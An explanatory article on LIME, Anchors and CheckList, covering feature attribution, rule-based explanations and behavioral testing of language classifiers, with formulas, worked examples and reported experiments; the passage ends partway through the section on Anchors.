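# From LIME to Anchors and CheckList: feature attribution, rules and behavioral testing of language models

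## Black-box models, held-out accuracy and three ways to check a model

LIME, Anchors and CheckList are three methods for checking a machine-learning model using only its inputs and outputs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) takes a single prediction and scores how much each part of the input, such as each word of a sentence, contributed to it. Anchors also starts from a single prediction but returns a rule: when certain words are present, the model almost always gives the same answer. With CheckList, users write down how a model should behave, generate many sentences to test that behavior, and count how often the model gets them wrong.

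The same small group of researchers produced LIME, Anchors and CheckList. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) at KDD, a data-mining conference. Marco Tulio Ribeiro was then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, Carlos Guestrin was his adviser, and Sameer Singh worked in the same department. Singh had moved to the University of California, Irvine, by the time the three published *Anchors* (2018) at AAAI, a general AI conference. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues described CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics. Ribeiro had by then joined Microsoft Research, and Tongshuang Wu, who was new to the group, was a doctoral student at Washington. ACL (2020) gave the CheckList paper its Best Paper award.

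### Deciding whether to trust a model

All this work addresses a practical problem. People decide whether to deploy a model and whether to act on its outputs, but they usually cannot read the model itself. A person can follow a short decision tree on a page, but a neural network is a very large collection of numbers, and reading them would not help. Ribeiro's (2018) dissertation, *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning*, treated this as a failure of communication between models and the people who train, deploy and use them.

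In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trust in a single prediction from trust in the model as a whole. A doctor who sees a model's diagnosis of flu has to decide whether to act on that prediction. The hospital had to decide earlier whether the model would behave reasonably across all its patients. The answers can differ, since a good model can be wrong about a particular patient and a bad one can happen to be right.

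The standard way to make the hospital's decision is to measure the model's held-out accuracy. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels. A sentiment classifier, for instance, labels a restaurant review positive, negative or perhaps neutral. Its developers collect reviews with known labels, train the model on most of them and set the rest aside. Held-out accuracy is the share of the set-aside reviews that the model labels correctly, so a model that labels 930 of 1,000 correctly has a held-out accuracy of 93%. This test catches a serious fault, a model that has memorized its training examples and can do nothing else, but it misses other faults.

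### Why held-out accuracy can mislead

Developers normally make the held-out set by splitting one dataset at random. Any peculiarities of the dataset therefore appear in both the training set and the held-out set, and a model that relies on them scores well on both.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a decision rule of this kind a shortcut, meaning that it performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. The paper's simplest example is a network that recognizes cows by the grass around them and so misses a cow on a beach. A more worrying example is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there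 to make its predictions. Testing it on more scans from the same hospitals would have produced the same misleadingly high score.

Language datasets also contain misleading clues like the metal token. In natural language inference, a classifier is given two sentences and must label whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Crowd workers created much of the data for this task by writing a second sentence for each label to go with a given first sentence. Asked to contradict a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that the woman is *not* taking money for any of them. Many workers used negation this way, so "no", "never" and "nobody" became strong clues to the label "contradiction". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured how well such clues predict the label by training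 a simple text classifier on the second sentence alone. It labeled 67% of the test set of SNLI, a standard dataset, correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. They then tested three models that used both sentences. The best scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on the examples the simple classifier had got right and 72.7% on those it had got wrong.

So the models had learned something beyond the clues, but much less than the headline figure suggested. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a harder test set for the same task, in which superficial strategies, such as assuming that sentences with the same words imply each other, give the wrong answer. BERT, then a state-of-the-art language model, did very poorly on it.

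Better test data sometimes reveals that a model relies on irrelevant clues. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% held-out accuracy, relying largely on irrelevant words in the message headers. On separately collected web pages about the same subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than chance. But someone has to suspect a problem before going to the trouble of collecting new data, and cleaning an existing dataset is harder than it looks. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that deleting every contradiction containing the word "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, where it would become a clue for them.

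Even if the test data were perfectly representative, accuracy would have another weakness. It is a single number, so it doesn't show where the errors are. About 18% of the sentences in the validation set of SST-2, a collection of movie reviews, contain negation. A model that classified all the other sentences correctly and guessed at random on these would still score about 91%.

Reporting accuracy separately for negated sentences can still miss a model's failure to handle negation. In the CheckList paper, Ribeiro and colleagues did this for BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, and found accuracies of 91.5% and 93.9% on the negated sentences. But when they wrote short sentences of the form "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed on 84.8% of them, while RoBERTa failed on only 7.2%. BERT probably did better on the real reviews because a review containing "not" usually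 has plenty of other evidence about whether the writer liked the film, so a model can label it correctly without handling the negation.

Leaderboards, which rank models by held-out accuracy, encouraged a more optimistic view of them. Guestrin told the Allen School (2020), the University of Washington's computer science school, that models near or above human accuracy still showed critical failures under careful evaluation. Singh complained that everyone knew the models were worse than their rankings, "but there isn't a structured way to test them," in a quote reprinted in UC Irvine's *Sameer Singh Wins Best Paper Award at ACL 2020* (2020).

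### Working from the outside

A black-box method, also called model-agnostic, uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Someone who types reviews into a commercial sentiment service and writes down the labels is using one. These methods mainly rely on perturbations, which are changed copies of an input used to see whether and how the output changes. A competent sentiment classifier should change its answer when "not" is removed from "The food is not poor", but not when "food" is replaced with "service".

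Black-box methods can explain or test models that are too complex to read. Ribeiro argued that using only readable models loses too much accuracy on many tasks, because the vocabulary of ordinary reviews is already too large for a short list of rules, even before considering how words such as "not" interact with their neighbors. Black-box methods also let a developer compare two quite different models on the same terms, or replace a model without learning a new kind of explanation. Sometimes they are the only option, as when CheckList tested sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon through their paid interfaces, where customers see only the outputs.

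Black-box methods need many calls to the model, and Ribeiro conceded that where the law or ethics demands an exact explanation, a model that nobody can read may be unacceptable however well one probes it. These methods also miss things that can only be found by looking inside the model. Negation is again a good example. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight language models (models whose internal numbers anyone may download) prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", and checked whether each model rated a correct next word above an incorrect one. The models were right 92% to 97% of the time on the versions without negation, but only 45% to 58% of the time with negation, which is close to chance.

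A tester working from the outside would have found that failure but could not have taken the next step. Zhou and colleagues switched off some of the later attention modules, the components that carry information between words, and accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. The models did have components that could handle negation, but a shortcut in the later layers was overriding them. The two models examined most closely have only seven and eight billion parameters, so the study is limited evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. It does show that shortcuts on negation persisted after the generation of models that CheckList tested.

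### One sentence, three answers

"The food is not poor" is one of CheckList's own test sentences, and it makes a convenient way to compare the methods. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels it positive. (The CheckList authors accept either positive or neutral as correct.)

LIME would give each of the five words a score. "Poor" might count toward negative, "not" might count more strongly toward positive, and "the", "food" and "is" might score near zero. A reader would learn that the prediction depends on "not". But the scores apply only to this sentence and its close variants, so the reader couldn't use them to work out the effect of "not" in "The food is not good".

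Anchors would return a rule such as "if 'not' and 'poor' both appear, the prediction is positive." Ribeiro and colleagues report a rule of this form for "not bad" in their own experiments. A reader can see from the rule that it covers only sentences containing both words and doesn't explain predictions for other sentences.

CheckList would treat the sentence as one case among many. Its user writes a pattern and fills the gaps with different nouns and negative adjectives to get a long list of sentences like "It isn't a lousy customer service", each with an acceptable answer attached. The test then measures how often the model fails on these sentences. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested Google's service in November 2019, it failed on 54.2% of them. That figure shows roughly how often the service fails on sentences like these, but not why.

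Suppose instead that the classifier labels the sentence negative. LIME's scores might show "poor" outweighing "not". The anchor might shrink to the single word "poor", which would mean that adding "not" makes almost no difference to the prediction. But neither output marks the prediction as a mistake. The reader has to know that "not poor" is no complaint. With CheckList, a person writes down the acceptable answers beforehand, and the comparison is then automatic. The main difference between the two approaches is that an explanation describes what the model does, right or wrong, while a test requires someone to decide first which answers are right. A test can therefore find only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to write down.

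It also makes any simple ranking of the methods suspect. Ribeiro wrote that "Different information needs require different explanations", and gave lending as an example. An applicant who was refused a loan wants something like LIME's scores, to see what might improve the next application. A rule that gives sufficient conditions for refusal is of little use to the applicant, but may suit an engineer who wants to know where the system's decisions are stable.

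### What it would mean for a method to last

The classifiers in these papers mostly chose among a few labels, but models changed a great deal after 2020, and current language models write free text at length. This change raises two questions. Has behavioral testing, as in CheckList, held up better for language models than feature attribution, as in LIME? And in what sense did CheckList anticipate how people later evaluated models?

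Saying that the work has lasted could mean at least three things. It could mean that people still install, run and maintain the software. It could mean that the results still hold, so that the reported failures still turn up in newer models and the claimed benefits for users still appear when others repeat the experiments. Or it could mean that the idea has changed how people evaluate models, even if they have never run the original code.

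These three can easily diverge. A package may stay popular after researchers have shown that its output is unreliable. The 54.2% failure rate applies to a service as it stood in 2019, and could be obsolete even as the habit of writing such tests spreads. Evidence about one, such as download counts, therefore cannot settle the other two.

A later evaluation may resemble CheckList without having been influenced by it, because the basic idea was not new in 2020. Ribeiro and colleagues took the term "behavioral testing" from software engineering, citing a 1995 textbook, and McCoy and colleagues had published their purpose-built test set for language inference in 2019. To credit CheckList with influence, we would want evidence that the later evaluation's developers cited the paper, reused its tests or adopted its particular way of organizing them.

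## Feature attribution: how LIME explains a single prediction

An explanation made up of scores, like LIME's, is called a feature attribution. The argument for showing people these scores is that they often know things about a subject that the model doesn't, and can use that knowledge to reject a bad reason if they see it. Ribeiro and colleagues return to the doctor deciding whether to act on a diagnosis of flu. LIME also gives her a short list of reasons: the patient's sneezing and headache counted toward flu, and the absence of fatigue counted against it. She can compare these reasons with what she knows about flu, which she couldn't do with the diagnosis alone.

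Explanations matter most for faults that held-out accuracy does not reveal. The LIME paper cites a case from Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich in which a patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the label in both the training and the validation data. Someone reading the records and predictions would find this very hard to notice, but the ID number would appear in the explanations. The newsgroup classifier had a similar fault, because the header word "Posting" appeared in 22% of its training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. In an earlier study by Groce and colleagues, people looked at many mistakes made on the newsgroup data without noticing the problem, and researchers had published classifiers with the same fault.

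Explanations can also make people more comfortable with a wrong prediction. Inception, an image classifier from Google, labeled a picture of an acoustic guitar as an electric guitar, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. O'Reilly's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* describes a picture of a tree frog for which Inception's second guess was "pool table". LIME highlighted the frog's hands and eyes, which look a little like billiard balls on green cloth. Both mistakes seem more forgivable once we see where they came from. But a plausible explanation would have this effect even if it were wrong about the model, so the LIME paper claims that explanations help people to trust and use models if the explanations are faithful and intelligible.

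### Turning an input into parts a person can recognize

Many text classifiers convert words into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a reader can't interpret. LIME therefore uses two versions of each input. The model receives $x$, a list of $d$ numbers. The interpretable representation, $x'$, is a list of $d'$ zeros and ones that record whether each recognizable part of the input is present.

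For text, the parts are words. Ribeiro's (2016) blog post *LIME* uses the sentence "I hate this movie", for which $x'$ is (1, 1, 1, 1). Deleting "this" gives (1, 1, 0, 1), or "I hate movie". For images, the parts are superpixels, which are patches of similar, adjacent pixels. A zero means LIME has grayed out the patch.

The choice of parts limits what LIME can explain. The paper's example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the prediction.

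### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME next makes many perturbations of the input. For each one, it randomly chooses how many words to keep, then which ones. The result is a list of zeros and ones, $z'$. LIME converts this list back into the model's input format, $z$, and runs the model to get $f(z)$, the probability of the label being explained. If there are several possible labels, LIME explains each separately.

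Some of these perturbations keep nearly the whole sentence and others keep only a word or two. LIME gives more weight to those that remain close to the original, using a proximity kernel:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original and the perturbation. "Why Should I Trust You?" suggests cosine distance for text, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, and straight-line distance for images. The width, $\sigma$, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. An exact copy of the input has weight 1, a perturbation at distance $\sigma$ has weight 0.37, and one at $2\sigma$ has weight 0.02.

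LIME then fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one near this input. The paper uses a linear surrogate, $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$, where $w_g$ is a list of weights, one per word. Its prediction for a perturbation is just the sum of the weights of the words still present. The weighted squared loss measures how badly it imitates the model:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

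$\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of perturbed copies of the input. For each copy, LIME squares the difference between the model's probability and the surrogate's prediction, then multiplies the result by the proximity weight, so errors on copies close to the original count the most.

A surrogate with a weight for each of several hundred words might imitate the model well, but nobody could take it in. The full definition of a LIME explanation, $\xi(x)$, therefore includes a penalty for complexity:

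$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G}\ \bigl[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)\,\bigr]$$

$G$ is the set of allowed surrogates, here linear models, and argmin means "choose the $g$ that makes this total smallest". In the paper, the complexity penalty $\Omega(g)$ is a strict limit, equal to zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ words and infinite if it uses more.

Finding the best $K$ words exactly would take too long, because there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose even six words from a hundred. LIME instead uses a shortcut called K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of linear regression that penalizes the size of the weights, which forces many of them to be exactly zero. If the penalty is high enough, every weight is zero, and as it falls, words enter the model one after another. K-Lasso stops when $K$ words have entered, discards their Lasso weights, and calculates new ones by weighted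 least squares.

The resulting weights predict how the classifier's output will change if words are removed, so a user can check them by removing words. In an example from Ribeiro's blog post, a classifier gave a newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of belonging to the "atheism" class. LIME gave the header words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12, so removing both should have lowered the probability to about 0.31. Ribeiro reports that it did.

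Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* (2025) uses a spam filter for YouTube comments as an example. In the variations that Molnar lists of the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", the probability of spam was 0.99 whenever "channel!" remained and 0.17 whenever it was missing. Only "channel!" got a nonzero weight. For the harmless comment "PSY is a good guy", every weight was zero because the filter's prediction stayed the same whichever word was missing. A zero weight therefore means only that removing the word made no difference in that comment, and the same word could still matter in another.

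The time needed to explain a prediction depends on how quickly the model runs and on $N$, the number of perturbations. With $N$ = 5,000, a laptop explained a prediction from a random forest, a model that here combines 1,000 decision trees, in under three seconds. Explaining each Inception prediction took about ten minutes. "Why Should I Trust You?" leaves the question of how many samples are enough to future work. Choosing $\sigma$ is also difficult. The paper tunes LIME's settings by cross-validation in its simulated experiments, but Molnar considers the choice of neighborhood an unsolved problem for data in tables, where changing $\sigma$ can reverse an explanation.

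The authors' *lime* package also differs a little from the paper. According to its documentation, it fits the weights by ridge regression, which shrinks them without forcing them to zero, and uses Lasso to choose the words only if the user asks for it. It also adds an intercept, which is the surrogate's prediction when every word is absent.

### When two words work together

A linear surrogate adds up separate contributions, which is a problem when words change each other's meaning. In an invented example, a sentiment classifier gives a positive score of 0.9 to a review containing "not" and "bad". Suppose we make three more versions of the review by deleting only "not", only "bad", or only those two words, and then fit a linear surrogate with an intercept to all four versions, weighted equally.

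| Words present | Classifier's positive score | Surrogate's prediction | Classifier minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.9 | 0.65 | +0.25 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| "not" only | 0.4 | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| neither | 0.6 | 0.35 | +0.25 |

The best fit has an intercept of 0.35, a weight of +0.3 for "not" and a weight of 0 for "bad". It misses every case by 0.25.

Each weight is an average of two different effects. Adding "not" raises the score by 0.8 when "bad" is present (from 0.1 to 0.9) but lowers it by 0.2 when "bad" is absent (from 0.6 to 0.4), so its average is +0.3. Adding "bad" raises the score by 0.5 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.5 when "not" is absent, so its average is 0. Someone reading these weights would conclude that "bad" is irrelevant, although deleting it from the actual review cuts the score from 0.9 to 0.4, and that "not" is a positive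 word, although it lowers the score when "bad" is absent.

Now suppose the kernel is so narrow that the version with neither word has almost no weight. A linear surrogate can fit the other three versions perfectly, with an intercept of −0.4, a weight of +0.8 for "not" and a weight of +0.5 for "bad". These weights correctly describe what happens when we delete either word alone. But "bad" has gone from irrelevant to strongly positive only because the neighborhood changed. For the version with neither word, the surrogate predicts −0.4, which isn't a possible score.

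*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) contains a real explanation much like this one. It applies LIME to the prediction of an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes text in order, for the sentence "This is not bad." Both "not" and "bad" got positive weights. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that only the combination of the two words made the prediction positive, and that the weights reflect this even though the surrogate doesn't represent interactions explicitly. That seems fair for this sentence, but only a reader who already understands "not bad" would see it. The same two positive weights would appear if the model had learned that "bad" is a compliment.

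The LIME paper acknowledges that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. It proposes measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbations and showing this to the user. The released package returns $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's scores that the surrogate accounts for. In the invented example, $R^2$ is only 0.26 for the equally weighted fit, which is a useful warning, but it is 1 for the narrow fit. A high $R^2$ shows only that the surrogate matches the model within the chosen neighborhood, so it is less informative when that neighborhood is narrow.

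### Choosing which explanations to show

Explaining one prediction can help a doctor decide about one patient, but a hospital has to judge the whole model. For this, the LIME paper introduces submodular pick, a method that shows a person several explanations chosen to represent the model's behavior together. Because people have limited patience, the method starts with a budget, $B$, for the number of explanations a person will look at.

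It first runs LIME on all $n$ available examples and puts the results in a table, $\mathcal{W}$, with a row for each example and a column for each word. The entry $\mathcal{W}_{ij}$ is the size of the weight of word $j$ in explanation $i$, ignoring its sign. Each word then gets an overall importance:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{W}_{ij}}$$

A word that contributes to many predictions gets a high importance. The value of a set of explanations, $V$, is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of them:

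$$c(V,\mathcal{W},I) = \sum_{j=1}^{d'} \mathbb{1}_{[\exists i \in V:\ \mathcal{W}_{ij} > 0]}\ I_j$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't, so each word counts once however often it appears. The paper calls this total "coverage", which here describes a set of explanations, not the share of inputs that a rule applies to. A second explanation based only on "Posting" adds nothing to the total, so the method selects explanations based on other words.

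Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm builds one greedily, repeatedly adding the explanation that increases the total most until it has $B$ of them. The total is submodular, meaning that an explanation adds less the more the set already covers. A standard theorem therefore guarantees that the greedy set reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best achievable total.

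Submodular pick takes a lot of computation because it needs an explanation for every candidate before it can choose any. Explaining a thousand documents with 5,000 perturbations each would take five million runs of the model. The method also relies on the same features recurring across examples. Words recur, but a superpixel in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in the next, and "Why Should I Trust You?" leaves images to future work.

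### Tests with simulated users

"Why Should I Trust You?" tests whether LIME's explanations are faithful by using models for which the words behind each prediction are already known. It trains two readable kinds of model, sparse logistic regression and decision trees, to classify reviews of books and DVDs, and limits each to using at most ten words for any one prediction. It then counts how many of those words appear in a ten-word explanation.

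In Ribeiro's dissertation, LIME recovered 92.1% of the words that logistic regression used to classify book reviews, and 97.0% of those that decision trees used. On DVD reviews, the figures were 90.2% and 97.8%. A greedy method, which deletes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes, recovered about 64% for logistic regression on book reviews but only 37% for decision trees. Deleting a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction. LIME deletes words in random combinations, so it can detect words whose effect appears only when others are missing.

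Finding the right words with recall above 90% is a good result, but the case was easy because the models used very few words. Recall doesn't measure whether LIME's weights had the right size or sign, and there is no list of true reasons for a neural network's prediction to compare against.

"Why Should I Trust You?" then simulated users deciding whether to trust individual predictions. It randomly labeled a quarter of the features untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated user had to judge whether the prediction was trustworthy from the explanation alone. The paper scored these judgments with F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when the user trusts too much or too little. LIME scored between 91.8 and 96.7 across four types of model and two datasets, and the greedy method between 45.0 and 58.1.

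The greedy method was at a disadvantage here because it doesn't produce weights. Its simulated user rejected any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word, while LIME's simulated user could work out whether the word mattered. The Parzen method is a fairer comparison. It approximates the model globally and then measures how the approximation changes around the input. On random forests it scored 94.3 and 94.2, against 96.2 and 96.1 for LIME, so the advantage of fitting locally was sometimes small.

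The gap between explanation methods was much larger when simulated users had to choose between two models. This experiment added ten artificial features that were linked to the labels in the training and validation data but not in the test data. It used pairs of random forests with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart. Users picked the better forest most often with LIME and submodular pick, especially when they saw only a few explanations. With Parzen explanations, they did only slightly better than chance.

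### Tests with people

The first human experiment used two versions of the newsgroup classifier, the original and one trained after many of the words that wouldn't generalize were removed by hand. The original was more accurate on the newsgroup test set (94.0% versus 88.6%) but less accurate on the 1,638 separately collected web pages (57.3% versus 69.0%).

They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six documents, with at most six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each of the four settings had 100 workers. The percentages are the shares of workers who chose correctly.

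| Explanation method | Documents chosen at random | Documents chosen by submodular pick |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 68% | 75% |
| LIME | 80% | 89% |

The 89% is impressive because anyone going by test accuracy would have chosen the wrong classifier. Both the explanation method and the choice of documents affected the results. LIME beat the greedy method, and people did better than the 50% expected from guessing. But every group saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done with the documents and predictions alone.

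In the second experiment, Mechanical Turk workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each worker looked at ten explanations, each containing ten words, and marked the words that the classifier shouldn't use. Ten people did this first, and retraining the classifier without each person's marked words produced ten new classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of those ten, and five more on each of the resulting fifty, which produced 250 classifiers. None of the workers knew that the web pages existed.

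Accuracy on the web pages rose from 57% to 74%, five points higher than with the version the authors had cleaned themselves. Each final classifier took an average of about 11 minutes' work, spread over three people. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. At least half of them had selected 174 of the roughly 200 words removed along each path with submodular pick. This is probably the strongest evidence in the paper, because the model improved on a measure the workers couldn't see. But it covers only the simplest kind of repair. In their position paper on model-agnostic methods, Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that using richer feedback than "don't use this word" was still a challenge, particularly without access to the model's internals.

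The smaller husky and wolf experiment tested whether people would notice a deliberately bad classifier. The classifier was trained on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the model misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf with no snow in the picture. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it distinguished huskies from wolves, then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

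Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model and 12, nearly half, named snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow. Such a large change is hard to dismiss, even with so few people. But no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and being asked the same questions again might itself make a student suspicious.

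The human experiments mostly used faults visible as single features, such as a header word, the name of a frequent poster or a patch of snow. A list of scored features can display these faults, and a person needs no technical knowledge to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. Mishandled negation is harder to spot in such a list because the fault is in how words combine, and no single word looks out of place. The participants also had to choose, repair or criticize a model, but not predict its output on new inputs, a harder task that Ribeiro and colleagues, among others, tested later.

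### How far an explanation reaches

The LIME paper says that an explanation can be faithful locally without being faithful globally. A feature that matters across the whole dataset may have no effect on a particular prediction, and vice versa. The position paper adds that explanations of different predictions may be inconsistent, because a flexible model can use the same feature differently depending on which other features are present. Two LIME explanations may therefore both be right even if they give the word "not" opposite signs.

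In his dissertation, Ribeiro called the resulting problem unclear coverage. A person may apply an insight to inputs the explanation doesn't cover. LIME uses a kernel to define a neighborhood when it fits the surrogate, but the reader sees only the words and their weights, and has to guess whether a new sentence is close enough for those weights to apply.

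## Rules: how Anchors states a sufficient condition

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed Anchors to fix LIME's unclear coverage. Their paper illustrates the problem with two predictions by an LSTM sentiment classifier. The classifier labeled "This movie is not bad" positive, and a sentence containing "not" and "good" negative. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in the first case and a negative weight in the second. Someone who had seen only the first explanation would probably expect "not" to make other sentences more positive too. To apply a LIME explanation to a new sentence, the reader also has to add up the weights of the words in it. With the anchor for the first sentence, the reader only has to check whether "not" and "bad" are both present.

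*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a workshop paper from the same year as LIME, had proposed rules of this kind. It argued that explanations should let people predict a model's behavior often (coverage), correctly (precision) and without much effort. Its method, then called aLIME, looked for the shortest rule with a precision of at least 95%. The paper tested the method only with simulated users. The 2018 paper made high coverage an explicit goal, improved the search and added an experiment with people.

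### Precision and coverage

A rule $A$ is a set of conditions that are all true of the input $x$. For text, each condition is the presence of a word. For a table of personal data, a condition might be "married" or "aged 29 to 37". $A(z)$ equals 1 if another input $z$ meets every condition, and 0 otherwise.

Like LIME, Anchors makes random perturbations of the input. The perturbation distribution, $D$, determines which perturbations are likely, and $D(z|A)$ is the same distribution restricted to perturbations that satisfy the rule. The precision of a rule is

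$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z|A)}\bigl[\mathbb{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\bigr]$$

Here $f$ gives the model's label, not the probability that LIME uses. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average, so precision is the share of perturbations satisfying the rule that get the same label as the original. Coverage is the share of all perturbations that satisfy the rule:

$$\mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\bigl[A(z)\bigr]$$

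A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least $\tau$, which the paper sets to 0.95.

For example, suppose that the classifier labels a version of the invented review from the discussion of LIME positive when its score is above 0.5, and that the four versions are equally likely. The versions with both "not" and "bad" (0.9) or neither word (0.6) are then positive, and those with only "not" (0.4) or only "bad" (0.1) are negative.

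| Rule | Versions that satisfy it | Of these, labeled positive | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 4 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| {not} | 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| {bad} | 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| {not, bad} | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |

Only {not, bad} is an anchor. It captures the interaction between the two words, which LIME's linear surrogate missed. But the rule is sufficient, not necessary, since the version with neither word is positive too. It also doesn't show how much each word matters, or whether the classifier was nearly certain or just over the cutoff.

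A real review has far too many possible perturbations to check them all, so Anchors has to estimate precision from a sample. The paper therefore asks for a rule that meets the threshold with high probability:

$$P\bigl(\mathrm{prec}(A) \ge \tau\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

With $\delta$ set to 0.05, Anchors allows two separate kinds of error. Up to 5% of the perturbations that satisfy an anchor may get a different label, and there may be a 5% chance that the sample was misleading and the true precision is below 95%. If several rules qualify, Anchors selects the one with the highest coverage.

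### Finding a rule without trying them all

A review with 20 different words has more than a million possible rules, so Anchors builds rules one condition at a time, starting from the empty rule, which applies to everything. In the first round, it estimates the precision of every rule with a single condition, keeps the most promising ones, and extends each by one condition for the next round.

Each estimate of a rule's precision requires running the model on perturbations that satisfy the rule. Giving every candidate the same number of runs would waste most of them on obviously poor rules, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is a machine, its precision is the average payout, and one play means running the model on one perturbation and checking whether the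 label stays the same.

Anchors uses an existing bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB, which keeps a lower and an upper bound on the precision of every candidate rule. At each step, the algorithm picks the rule with the highest estimated precision and, among the others, the rule with the highest upper bound. It samples each once more and updates their bounds. It stops when the second rule's upper bound exceeds the first rule's lower bound by no more than a tolerance, $\epsilon$, which the paper sets to 0.1.

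Suppose the leader's precision is probably between 0.75 and 0.95, the closest rival's between 0.68 and 0.89, and a third rule's between 0.40 and 0.70. The rival's upper bound is 0.14 above the leader's lower bound, so the algorithm keeps sampling those two and ignores the third. If more samples raise the leader's lower bound to 0.82 and lower the rival's upper bound to 0.87, the difference is 0.05, which is below the tolerance of 0.1, so the algorithm stops. The chosen rule's precision is then within 0.1 of the best candidate's with probability at least $1-\delta$.

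The best candidate rule must also meet the precision threshold, $\tau = 0.95$, to count as an anchor. If $\tau$ lies between the lower and upper bounds on the rule's precision, Anchors keeps sampling until the lower bound rises above $\tau$ or the upper bound falls below it.

A search that kept only one rule per round could never undo a bad choice. In the invented review, {not} and {bad} tie at 50% precision in the first round, which is harmless because both lead to {not, bad}. But if the review also contained "film", which the classifier ignores and half of the perturbations leave out, {film} would have 50% precision too. A search that chose it would end up with {film, not, bad}, which has perfect precision but 12.5% coverage instead of 25%. Keeping two rules per round would avoid this, because at least one of them would be {not} or {bad}.

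The paper therefore uses beam search, which keeps the best $B = 10$ candidates in each round. The search stores the anchor with the highest coverage found so far and discards any candidate that doesn't cover more, because adding conditions can never increase coverage. It ends when no candidates remain. If no shorter rule qualifies, it can always return one that lists every feature of the input, although such a rule is useless for predicting anything else. Each explanation in the paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

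Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, however, that adding a condition can reduce precision. If the cutoff in the invented example were 0.35 instead of 0.5, three of the four versions would be positive, so the empty rule would have a precision of 75%, while {bad} would still have a precision of 50%. A search that builds rules by adding conditions is therefore not guaranteed to find the best one.

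### What the rules looked like

For text, the 2018 paper replaces missing words with random words of the same part of speech, favoring words with similar meanings. For data in tables, it keeps the values named in the rule and takes the rest of the row from another example. For images, it keeps some superpixels and puts a different picture behind them.

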